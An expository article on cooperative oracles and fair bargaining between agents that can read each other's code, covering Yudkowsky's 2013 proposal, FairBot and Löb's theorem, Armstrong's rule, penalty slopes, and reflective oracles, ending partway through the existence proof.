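# Cooperative oracles and bargaining without exploitation between agents with different notions of fairness

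## Background: games, bargains and programs that know each other's code

Cooperative oracles are a mathematical construction for agents that can predict one another and want to work together, but disagree about how to divide the gains fairly. The subject belongs to game theory, draws on some mathematical logic, and starts from a practical difficulty in bargaining. An agent that accepts any offer better than nothing will tend to get offers barely better than nothing, but if it accepts only what it considers fair, it will get nothing whenever it meets someone who sincerely sees fairness differently.

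In a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that an agent can accept a bargain it thinks unfair, so long as the other side also ends up worse off than it would have been under the bargain the agent considers fair. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues turned this idea into definitions and proofs, which Garrabrant (2017) set out in *Cooperative Oracles* and its companion posts. The "oracle" is a device that programs can consult about each other's behaviour. The work uses a little standard game theory and one less standard idea about programs that read each other's source code.

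### Players, strategies and utility

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as a set of players, each with a finite list of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, one for each action, that add up to 1. A player's payoff from a combination of mixed strategies is the average of their payoffs from each combination of actions, weighted by its probability. If a player has only two actions, the probability of the first describes the whole strategy.

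The payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent how much an agent values each outcome, based on the agent's choices between gambles. For example, a person might prefer a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and Paris to staying at home. If Rome has utility 1 and home has utility 0, the utility of Paris is the chance of Rome that would make the person indifferent between a lottery over Rome and home and a guaranteed trip to Paris. If that chance is 70%, Paris has utility 0.7. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, lists the assumptions behind this procedure, chiefly that the agent can rank any two prospects and that the rankings are consistent with each other. These assumptions guarantee that there is a function u under which the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes.

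If u describes an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, so the utility function is not unique. In the example, we could instead assign 100 to Rome and 20 to home, which would put Paris at 76. The person would make the same choices on either scale.

For this reason nobody can directly compare the utilities of two agents. The statement "each side gets 12, so the split is even" means nothing on its own, because doubling the second agent's scale turns the same outcome into 12 and 24. People work around this by using money or by imagining themselves in the other person's position, but neither method works for arbitrary agents. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a clarification to his post that there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly, so his argument has to take some notion of a fair outcome as given.

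### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with Tanya and Cinque, who have been arrested for robbing a bank and are held in separate cells. Each can confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual silence to mutual confession. The game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to psychologists.

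Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". Garrabrant uses a compact version in *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*. Player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, and their utilities are

U1 = 2q − p and U2 = 2p − q.

In words, cooperating costs the player who does it 1 and gives the other player 2, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Setting p and q to 0 or 1 gives the four corners of the game, with player 1's utility first:

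| | Player 2 cooperates (q = 1) | Player 2 defects (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates (p = 1) | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 defects (p = 0) | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The formulas are probability-weighted averages of the payoffs at these corners. Player 1 gets 1 with probability pq, −1 with probability p(1 − q), 2 with probability (1 − p)q and 0 otherwise, so player 1's expected payoff is 2q − p.

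Player 1 controls only p, which enters U1 as −p. Whatever q is, lowering p by 0.1 raises U1 by 0.1, so player 1's best reply is always p = 0. The same reasoning gives q = 0 for player 2. Both then get 0, whereas full cooperation would have given each of them 1.

None of this requires comparing the two players' utilities. The dilemma depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so multiplying U2 by ten would leave it unchanged. Because the table is symmetric, (1, 1) can look like an even split, but that interpretation depends on the choice of scales.

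### Nash equilibrium and Kakutani's theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, p = q = 0. Correlated equilibrium is a looser notion that lets a shared signal coordinate what the players do. Flood and Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma, seem to have been interested in it because they thought it was a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

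Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. His first published proof, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), used a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani about functions whose values are sets. Garrabrant's construction uses the same theorem.

Take a region of ordinary space that is compact (it includes its own boundary and does not run off to infinity) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Take a rule that assigns to each point x of the region a set of points of the same region. The rule is a Kakutani map if it meets two conditions:

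- Each of the assigned sets is nonempty and convex.
- The graph of the rule is closed: if a sequence of points x approaches a limit, and points y chosen from their assigned sets approach a limit too, then the limit of the y's belongs to the set assigned to the limit of the x's.

By Kakutani's theorem, such a map always has a fixed point, meaning a point that belongs to the set the map assigns to it. Glicksberg (1952) restates the theorem and extends it to more general spaces.

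For example, suppose a radio station announces a forecast x, between 0 and 1, of the share of drivers who will take the coast road tomorrow. If x is below one half, drivers expect a quiet road and all take it, so the actual share is 1. If x is above one half, nobody takes it, and the actual share is 0. At exactly one half, drivers are indifferent, and any share from 0 to 1 could result. The rule that takes each forecast to the shares that could result is a Kakutani map. Its fixed point is x = 1/2, because a forecast of one half can result in a share of one half and so be accurate.

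Without convexity, there may be no correct forecast. If either every driver or no driver takes the coast road when the forecast is exactly one half, the set assigned to one half contains only 0 and 1, so it is not convex. The graph is still closed, but every forecast is wrong. The same can happen without a closed graph. If all the drivers take the road at exactly one half and all avoid it at anything above, each assigned set is a single point and therefore convex, but again no forecast comes true.

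Nash applied the theorem to best replies. He mapped each combination of mixed strategies to the set of all combinations in which every player makes a best reply to the others' strategies in the original combination. This set is convex because any random mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, and the map has a closed graph because the payoffs are continuous. A fixed point is a combination in which every player is making a best reply to the others, which is a Nash equilibrium. Randomising is essential because it fills the gap in the example of the drivers. The theorem does not determine which fixed point to choose when there are several.

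### Pareto optimality and the bargaining problem

An outcome in a given set is Pareto optimal if no other outcome in that set makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. The Pareto optimal outcomes form the Pareto frontier. In the p-and-q game, the frontier consists of the outcomes in which at least one player cooperates with certainty, so it excludes mutual defection. If both p and q are below 1, raising both by the same small amount e gives each player 2e and takes away e, so both gain. Once either probability reaches 1, the players can no longer raise both, and any further gain for one player is a loss for the other.

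So the frontier holds many points besides (1, 1). If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates with probability 0.75, player 1 gets 1.25 and player 2 gets 0.5. Swapping the roles gives 0.5 and 1.25. Both players prefer every frontier outcome in which the less cooperative player cooperates more than half the time to mutual defection, but they disagree about which of these outcomes to choose.

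This is the bargaining problem as Nash framed it: a compact, convex set of utility pairs that two parties could reach by agreement, and one special point, the fallback, which is what they get if they fail to agree. His own example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each man has a utility for each object. Nash's proposed trade has Bill hand over everything except the box and Jack hand over everything except the hat. On Nash's figures Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. But if Bill also keeps the ball, the gains are 14 and 4, and if instead Jack keeps the knife, they are 6 and 7. All three trades lie on the Pareto frontier, and all three beat the fallback of no trade, where both gain 0. (That Bill's 12 is larger than Jack's 5 means nothing, for the reason given above. Nash himself calls the utility functions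 arbitrary.)

Nash picked out the first trade by laying down conditions that a fair bargain should meet. No available outcome may be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetric, the two should gain equally. If they would settle on some outcome from a large set, they should still settle on it when other outcomes are removed. From these conditions he derived the rule of maximising the product of the two gains over the fallback. The three trades have products of 60, 56 and 42. Changing the scale of either man's utility multiplies every product by the same factor, so the rule selects the same outcome on any scale. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it selects (1, 1).

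Nash's answer is elegant, but it settles what is fair only between parties who both accept his conditions. He also assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences completely. An agent that rejects any of this may regard another point on the frontier as fair, and I can't point to anything in the mathematics that makes it irrational.

### Programs that read each other's source code

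Two agents have to be able to reach the frontier before they can disagree about where on it to settle. In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, the argument for defection, which would keep them short of the frontier, depends on holding the other player's action fixed. Suppose instead that the players are computer programs, and that each receives the other's source code as input before it acts. Changing player 1's program then changes player 2's input, and may change player 2's action. Game theorists study this as a new game in which the move is to submit a program. A Nash equilibrium of that game is called a program equilibrium.

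The earliest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and object that it is brittle, because two CliqueBots that differ in a trivial detail of notation defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes.

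Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if there is a proof, in the standard formal theory of arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. It is not obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation is consistent, since each would cooperate because the other provably does. Mutual defection looks just as consistent, with neither finding a proof that the other cooperates.

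A result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the tie. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". Löb's theorem holds that if the theory proves "□A implies A" for some statement A, then it proves A itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By the way the programs work, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
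2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So □(A and B) implies "A and B", and the theory can prove this implication.
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves "A and B".

Each program therefore finds its proof, and both cooperate. The argument requires only that each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, so FairBots with different code, even in different programming languages, also cooperate. Versions that search only for proofs up to a fixed length cooperate too, if that limit is large enough.

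Many readers find it hard to picture an agent reasoning through step 4. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives a more intuitive argument based on "betrayal", which means defecting against someone who provably cooperates. It redefines a fair player as one that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will not betray it. If such a player can prove that you cooperate, it can also prove that you do not betray it, so it cooperates. Hence fair players never betray anyone, and two players who know each other to be fair can cooperate for that reason alone. Löb's theorem is still needed to show that the two definitions of fairness agree.

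Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates too. A program that always defects is also unexploitable, but FairBot is more interesting because it can achieve mutual cooperation. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 1 when it could have defected and got 2. The same paper describes a second program, PrudentBot, that defects in this case but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

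In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues concede that full access to an opponent's code would be unusual even among artificial agents. They defend the assumption as a limiting case, since agents who deal with each other usually know something about how the other decides. In Garrabrant's work, agents still predict each other, but with reflective oracles instead of proofs. These oracles can give the probabilities with which programs act.

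Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate, but this doesn't determine the terms on which they do so. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), list the abundance of equilibria among the main obstacles to cooperation through transparency. Roughly, any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent can be an equilibrium between programs. In the p-and-q game, that means any outcome in which neither player gets less than 0. For example, two programs might each check that the other's code is exactly what it expects, and defect if it is not. When the checks succeed, the first always cooperates and the second cooperates with probability 0.7. Their utilities are 0.4 and 1.3, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other would then defect and leave it with 0 at best.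 The same pair with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium, and so is a pair in which both programs always cooperate when the checks succeed.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid some of this by showing the programs only a measure of how similar they are. In symmetric games of roughly this kind, and with a suitable measure, the only Pareto optimal equilibrium gives both players the same utility. This helps when the game is symmetric and both players see it as symmetric. Otherwise, programs built for different equilibria typically fail to cooperate. For example, if one player submits a program written for the 0.4 and 1.3 split and the other submits one for full cooperation, the checks fail, both programs defect, and both players get 0.

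## The informal argument: accept an unfair bargain only if the other side loses too

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky supposes that two agents know each other's source code, both know that they do, and can use this to make agreements that hold without outside enforcement. One way he mentions is "modal cooperation", a method from Barasz and colleagues that uses modal logic to reason about provability. His argument requires only that each agent can predict which deals the other will accept and can rely on the other to keep them.

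Call the agent whose policy is in question Alice, and the other agent Bob. In each pair of payoffs, Alice's comes first.

### Four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one of them cooperates, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. If both defect in every round, they end with (8, 8), which is a Nash equilibrium. If both cooperate in every round, they end with (12, 12), which is on the Pareto frontier. Yudkowsky thinks rational agents with this much knowledge of each other ought to end up somewhere on the frontier.

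The frontier includes other outcomes besides (12, 12). Compared with full cooperation, each round in which Bob defects while Alice cooperates lowers her total by 3 and raises his by 2. Suppose Alice reads Bob's code and finds that he will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that she cooperates in all four. That deal gives (9, 14). If Bob predicts from her code that she will refuse it, he will defect in every round, and both will get 8.

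Accepting would give Alice 9 instead of 8, but Yudkowsky considers it obvious that she should refuse. His reason is that other agents choose their offers by looking at what her code would accept. If she accepts anything above 8, an agent who has read her code has no reason to propose (12, 12), since it can get 14 by proposing (9, 14). (It can't demand a second whole round of defection, because that would leave her with 6.) So the best offer she will get from such an agent is (9, 14), which gives her 1 more than mutual defection and gives the other side 6 more. If her code refuses every deal slanted against her, the most the same agent can get from her is 12, by proposing (12, 12).

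But some opponents might insist on (9, 14) whatever Alice's code is, and if she refuses them she gets 8 instead of 9. Suppose a share r of the agents she meets adapt their offers to her code and the rest insist on (9, 14). Refusing then gives her 12r + 8(1 − r) on average, and accepting gives her 9, so refusing is better if more than a quarter of them adapt. The argument depends on this condition, which seems modest when agents can read each other's code.

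### The fair point N and the definition of unexploitability

Yudkowsky generalises from the example by assuming some fair outcome N, which is (12, 12) there. He describes N as "magical", meaning that he doesn't explain where it comes from. An agent is exploitable relative to N if it accepts any outcome in which it does worse than at N while its opponent does better.

He and others at a MIRI workshop wrote a definition of unexploitability on a whiteboard. It has two parts:

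- An agent should do worse than at N only if its opponent also does worse than at N.
- If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than at the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent also does worse than at the Nash equilibrium.

Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail. Suppose Alice and Bob would each get 8 if left alone, but Bob has a button that lowers Alice's payoff by 5 and his own by 1. He demands a payment worth 3 to each of them for not pressing it. If Alice pays, they end up with 5 and 11, which the definition forbids because she is below the equilibrium and he is above it. If she refuses and he presses the button, they get 3 and 7, which the definition allows because both are worse off. If Bob has read her code, he knows that she won't pay and that he would just lose 1 by pressing the button.

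### Bargains between the fair point and the fallback

The simplest way for Alice to satisfy the definition is to accept only N. She then gets 8 whenever she meets someone whose idea of fairness differs even slightly from hers. Yudkowsky's new idea was that the definition also permits bargains in between.

Suppose Bob sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. He sees (12, 12) as an unfair demand by Alice and will refuse it as indignantly as she refuses (9, 14). If Alice accepts (11, 13), Bob gets 13 instead of the 12 he would have got if he had shared her view. Other agents then have a reason to skew their own definitions of fairness in their own favor.

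Now suppose they settle on (10, 11), which is still better for both than the 8 they would each get from mutual defection. Bob gets 1 less than he would have got by agreeing with Alice, so nobody has a reason to adopt his view for the sake of this deal. Bob can reason the same way about Alice. By insisting on (12, 12), she gets 10 instead of the 11 she would have got under the split he considers fair, so he isn't rewarding her either.

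| Outcome | Alice, who thinks (12, 12) is fair | Bob, who thinks (11, 13) is fair |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 12) | Accepts | Refuses, because he falls short of 13 while she gets more than 11 |
| (11, 13) | Refuses, because she falls short of 12 while he gets more than 12 | Accepts |
| (10, 11) | Accepts, because she is 2 short and he is 1 short | Accepts, because he is 2 short and she is 1 short |

These numbers are slightly off, because the game doesn't allow (11, 13). On this stretch of the frontier, Alice loses 3 for every 2 that Bob gains, so if she gets 11, he can get at most about 12.67. If he gets 13, she can get at most 10.5. The argument still works if Bob's fair point is (10.5, 13), because Alice has to refuse it and (10, 11) gives each of them less than either fair point would.

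The agents can reach (10, 11) only as an average. If they fix their actions for all four rounds in advance, their totals are equal or differ by a multiple of 5. They can average (10, 11) by using a shared random draw to choose full cooperation with probability 0.45, the (9, 14) pattern with probability 0.2 and mutual defection with probability 0.35.

Yudkowsky's rule of thumb for negotiation is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the bargain you consider fair, and to make this policy clear to the other side. A penalty can't affect how Bob forms his view of fairness if he doesn't know about it. When agents can read each other's code, making the policy clear takes no extra effort.

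Yudkowsky asked his readers whether the idea was already known. Someone had suggested that it might be in the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and threats, but without naming a chapter. One reader compared it to zero-determinant strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which let one player force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Some of these strategies are extortionate: the other player does best by always cooperating, but gains less than the extortioner. Yudkowsky's rule also ties one side's payoff to the other's, but it is meant to protect a fair point.

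### The descending sequence and other clarifications

Yudkowsky later added three clarifications to the post. One is the point about even splits mentioned earlier, which is why he takes N as given. He had written the question of what N should be on the whiteboard as a second problem, and he hopes that working out how an agent should act on a notion of fairness it already has will give a hint about the answer.

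One commenter thought Nash's product rule already solved the second problem. In the four-round game, the rule does select (12, 12), where the product of the gains is 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 1 × 6 = 6 at (9, 14). The commenter claimed it was the only reasonable rule that doesn't depend on the scales of the utilities. But an agent can reject Nash's other conditions, and the rest of Yudkowsky's argument assumes that two agents may have different N's.

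Another clarification describes how an agent might choose its intermediate bargains. Alice lists outcomes that start at her fair point and become steadily more unfair to her and worse for Bob. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Bob gets 1 less for every 2 that Alice gives up, so her penalty slope, which is Bob's loss per unit that she falls short of her fair point, is 1/2. She may end the list well before the Nash equilibrium if the deals become too skewed, and she falls back on the equilibrium as a last resort. Bob makes a similar list from his own fair point.

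A commenter turned the list into a function that gives, for each payoff Alice might receive, the most she will let Bob have. The function must be increasing, so that a deal that is worse for her is also worse for him. Bob has his own function, and they settle on the highest point where the two functions meet. In Yudkowsky's similar version, each agent states a region of acceptable bargains, and they choose a Pareto optimal point in the overlap. Garrabrant later formalized this idea in *Cooperative Oracles*.

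In the four-round game, let x be Alice's payoff and y be Bob's. Suppose Alice's fair point is (12, 12), Bob's is (11, 13), and both use a penalty slope of 1/2. Then Alice limits Bob's payoff to y = 12 − (12 − x)/2, and Bob limits Alice's to x = 11 − (13 − y)/2. The solution is x = 10 and y = 11, which is the compromise in Yudkowsky's example.

Under the same equations, Bob gets less as his view of fairness becomes more skewed. If he agrees with Alice, he gets 12. If his fair point is (10.5, 13), the two functions meet at about (9.33, 10.67). If it is (9, 14), they meet at about (6.67, 9.33), where Alice would do worse than by defecting throughout, so both agents get 8 instead. This is why Yudkowsky says that the agents should be able to meet somewhere in the middle unless one of them has a completely skewed idea of fairness.

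Yudkowsky claims that an agent does worse against an opponent with a fixed strategy if it adopts an idea of fairness that favours itself more, and the figures for Bob support this. He also claims that an agent does worse on average by adopting a looser idea of fairness when some of the agents it meets might exploit it. If Alice knew that she would only ever meet a Bob who believes in (11, 13), she could adopt his view and get 11 instead of 10. She is better off keeping her own view only if enough other agents would take advantage of her flexibility, and he doesn't calculate how many that is. He thinks these incentives would push everyone towards a "Galactic Schelling Point", a standard of fairness that agents anywhere would converge on because each expects the others to do so. He adds that an agent shouldn't tailor its list to the opponent in a way that rewards skewed claims, since that would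 bring back the original problem.

To check that Bob loses too, Alice has to compare his final position, including his costs and his other options, with what he would have had under the deal she considers fair. Suppose Bob wants 100 paperclips, each worth $1.50 to him, and Alice considers $1 each a fair price. At that price he gains $50. He insists on 80 cents, so Alice offers him only 50 paperclips at 80 cents, for a gain of $35. That is $15 less than he would gain under the fair deal, but if a shop next door makes him the same offer, he can buy the other 50 there and gain $70 in total.

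### Armstrong's proposal: no penalty at all

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied with a rule that leaves both agents better off than they are at (10, 11). Each agent names the outcome on the Pareto frontier that it considers fair, and then receives the payoff that the other agent considers fair for it. Bob thinks Alice should get 11 and Alice thinks Bob should get 12, so the outcome is (11, 12). With Bob's corrected fair point of (10.5, 13), it would be (10.5, 12).

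Armstrong argues that this rule is unexploitable in some senses, because an agent's idea of fairness determines only what the other side gets. Bob can't get more than 12 by changing his mind about what he deserves. Armstrong also claims that no rule can do better if neither agent may get more than the other thinks is fair. This follows because his rule gives both agents that maximum.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a game in which two people have AI assistants that must agree on one of three meeting times. The three times give payoffs of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and both people get 0 if the assistants don't agree. If each assistant treats its own client's favourite time as the only fair one and holds out for it, there is no meeting. Under Armstrong's rule, each person gets the 1 that the other side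 considers fair for them, so they meet at the third time.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reach the same outcome with programs that compute their default actions and, if those would be wasteful, switch to an improvement both accept. They also prove a result that Armstrong's comment argues for only informally: under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to settle at least for the lowest payoff it could get anywhere on the Pareto frontier. That payoff is 1 in the meeting game, but the guarantee is worthless in the four-round game because the frontier includes outcomes where one player gets 0.

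Armstrong's outcome is usually not on the frontier, and he points out that the agents could then negotiate over the remaining gains. Each might offer to move its fair point towards the middle if the other does the same. He concedes that this allows blackmail. Another reader asked whether Alice could threaten Bob by changing her fair point, since she loses nothing by doing so. The reply in the thread was that she could, but that every system has this weakness. Even if a coin toss picked one agent to dictate the outcome, the agents could promise to be better or worse dictators depending on what the other promised.

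### Pirates and petty sadists

A more specific objection is that Armstrong's rule gives Bob no reason to treat Alice well. He gets 12 whether he considers (12, 12) or (9, 14) fair, but Alice gets 12 in the first case and only 9 in the second. The commenter who raised this objection agreed that neither player can gain by departing from the rule, but argued that this is not enough to make it stable. If Bob is indifferent, the theory does not determine what he will do, and Alice would be wise to assume the worst.

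The commenter illustrated this with a "pirate", an agent that ranks outcomes by its own utility and breaks ties by choosing the outcome that is worst for the other side. Pirates are rational in the usual sense, since game theory doesn't restrict how an agent breaks ties. A pirate facing Armstrong's rule will choose (9, 14) as its fair point, or something worse for Alice if it can find it.

Even a tiny penalty changes this. If Alice uses a penalty slope of 0.1, a pirate that insists on (9, 14) gets at most 11.7, so it does better by agreeing to (12, 12). The commenter also considers "petty sadists", who put a small positive value on the other side's losses. If Bob gains 0.05 for every unit that Alice loses, insisting on (9, 14) gives him an extra 0.15 but lowers his payoff by 0.3, so he agrees to (12, 12). If he gains 0.2 per unit, he insists on (9, 14) despite the penalty. To deter him, Alice's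 penalty slope has to be greater than the value he puts on each unit of her loss.

The commenter argues that when the incentive is exactly zero, the slightest noise in an agent, in its utility function or in the communication between agents can decide the result. This seems right, and it is a good reason to want some penalty, even if pirates and sadists seem too contrived to worry about.

The right size for the penalty is less clear. Two commenters observed that each agent has a reason to reduce its own penalty. In the example with fair points (12, 12) and (11, 13), Alice gets 10 when both slopes are 1/2. If she lowers hers to 0.1 while Bob keeps his, the outcome is about (10.42, 11.84), which is better for both. If Bob then lowers his to 0.1, they get about (10.89, 11.89). As the slopes approach zero, the outcome approaches Armstrong's (11, 12).

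The commenter who invented the pirates concluded that sufficiently intelligent agents with full access to each other's decision procedures would converge on Armstrong's outcome, and called punishment for unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation. Another commenter thought that an agent might as well use no penalty if it had reliably committed to ignoring blackmail. But such a commitment doesn't help against a pirate, because a pirate is only breaking a tie, not threatening Alice to get something out of her.

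Yudkowsky disagreed for a different reason. He imagined a population in which most agents hold out for N but a few would accept something more exploitative. The penalty must then be steep enough to keep everyone else from skewing their own fair points in the hope of meeting one of these few. If he is right, the slope depends on who else is in the population and can't shrink towards zero.

### Accepting with a probability

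The methods so far need bargains between the fair point and the fallback. Another commenter suggested a version in which Alice only accepts or rejects Bob's demand. If Bob demands (11, 13), Alice accepts with probability 0.8, and otherwise both defect throughout and get 8 each. Bob's expected payoff is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as he would have got by agreeing with her, so the demand gains him nothing. Alice's expected payoff is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.4.

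If Bob asks for any amount b above 12, Alice accepts with probability 4/(b − 8), which brings his expected payoff down to 12. She would accept (9, 14) two times out of three, for an expected payoff of about 8.67. This is slightly more than she gets by always refusing, and Bob still has no reason to ask for more than 12. The same method works in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse it.

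A reader objected that the strategy is still exploitable under Yudkowsky's definition, since Alice does worse than at N and Bob doesn't, as in the pirate problem. Alice can fix this by accepting slightly less often. If she accepts with probability 0.79, Bob gets 11.95 and Alice gets 10.37, so Bob now loses by making the demand and Alice has given up very little.

The commenter guessed that if both agents used this strategy, they would end up at about (11, 12), which is Armstrong's outcome. That looks too optimistic. If Alice proposes (12, 12), Bob accepts with probability 0.75 to hold her to 11, and he gets 11 as well. If Bob proposes his deal, they get (10.4, 12). Choosing between the two proposals by a fair coin toss gives (10.7, 11.5). Each refusal loses some of the potential gains, and Armstrong's rule avoids that loss by choosing an intermediate bargain directly.

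The same commenter also suggested avoiding the waste altogether by bringing in a third agent, Charlie. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $200. Alice thinks they should get $100 each, and Bob thinks he should get $110 and she should get $90. Under Armstrong's rule, Alice gets $90 and Bob gets $100, and Charlie can have the remaining $10. Bob gains nothing by claiming more. The danger is that Charlie might secretly pay Bob to make skewed demands. If such bribes are possible but hard to hide, the commenter would give agents who disagree slightly less than what the other side considers their fair share. If bribes are easy to hide, the commenter would bring in more agents. The scheme fails if everyone has to be part of the deal, because it needs an outsider to take the leftover money.

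### More than two players

Another reader asked how the principle would extend to three or more players, and whether an agent should allow bargains that give some players more than is fair at the expense of others. Nobody in the thread answered.

With more than two players, the meaning of "the other side" is unclear. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing $30, and Alice thinks $10 each is fair. Bob insists on a different split, and they compromise on $8 for Alice, $9 for Bob and $12 for Carol, with $1 going to waste. Alice might accept this, because Bob made the skewed demand and also gets less than $10. But if Carol then quietly gives Bob $1.50, Bob and Carol each have $10.50, and they have both profited at Alice's expense. Alice could prevent this by accepting less than her fair share only when every other player also gets less than theirs. But then Carol would lose money over a disagreement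 between Alice and Bob even if she had no part in it.

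## Reflective oracles: how programs can predict each other without contradiction

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that each agent can predict which deals the other will accept. FairBots make such predictions by searching for proofs. Each prediction is therefore a definite yes or no, but in some games no definite prediction can be right.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power. Each has the other's source code, predicts the other's choice correctly and picks the winning reply. If player 1 chooses heads, player 2 predicts this and chooses tails. But then player 1 predicts tails and chooses tails, which contradicts its choice of heads. Assuming that player 1 chooses tails leads to a contradiction in the same way.

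*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) opens with this example and quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who argued in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents by simulating them, but not while it is also taking part in the game. A device that reveals whether any ordinary program halts wouldn't help, because the opponent would then be a program that uses the device, and the device can't answer questions about such programs.

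Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. But the theory treats players as special objects that the description of a game has to list. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary programs inside a world that is itself a program, with the randomness coming from how these programs predict each other.

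### Queries and answers

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult during a computation. Here the programs can also flip coins, so their outputs can be random. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle's answer indicates, roughly, whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the oracle, even about its own behaviour.

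An oracle O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer 0, answer 1 or choose randomly between them. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query. The oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query therefore describes it completely.

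A program can use these yes-or-no answers to estimate a probability to any desired precision. It first queries whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then repeats the query with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of length 1/1024. If the probability exactly equals the threshold in a query, either answer is correct enough for the search, because the threshold is an endpoint of both halves.

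The freedom to randomise at ties is essential. Consider a "liar" program L that asks the oracle about itself and returns the opposite of the answer:

L = 1 − O(L, 1/2).

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, lets programs refer to their own code. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x is greater than 1/2, the oracle has to answer 1 with certainty, but then L never returns 1. If 1 − x is less than 1/2, the oracle has to answer 0 with certainty, but then L always returns 1. So x must be 1/2. L then returns 1 half the time, which makes the query an exact tie, and the oracle is allowed to answer ties at random.

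The oracle's coin can be biased. If the liar asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7 to be consistent, so that the liar returns 1 with probability 0.3.

With the threshold at 1/2, a program that returns the oracle's answer about itself unchanged can return 1 always, never or half the time without contradiction. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different answers about this program, whereas they all give the same answer about the liar.

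### Why a reflective oracle exists

An oracle has to handle all programs at once, not just the liar, including programs that query it about each other in long loops. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. Their proof resembles Nash's proof that equilibria exist, and it uses an extension of Kakutani's theorem to spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

They start from a candidate description of the oracle and the programs. It consists of two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives a value for each program, which is meant to be the probability that the program returns 1. They then define which revised lists are allowed, given the current ones:

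1. If the current value of M is greater than p, the revised probability of answering 1 to (M, p) is 1. If the value is less than p, the revised probability is 0. If they are equal, any revised probability is allowed.
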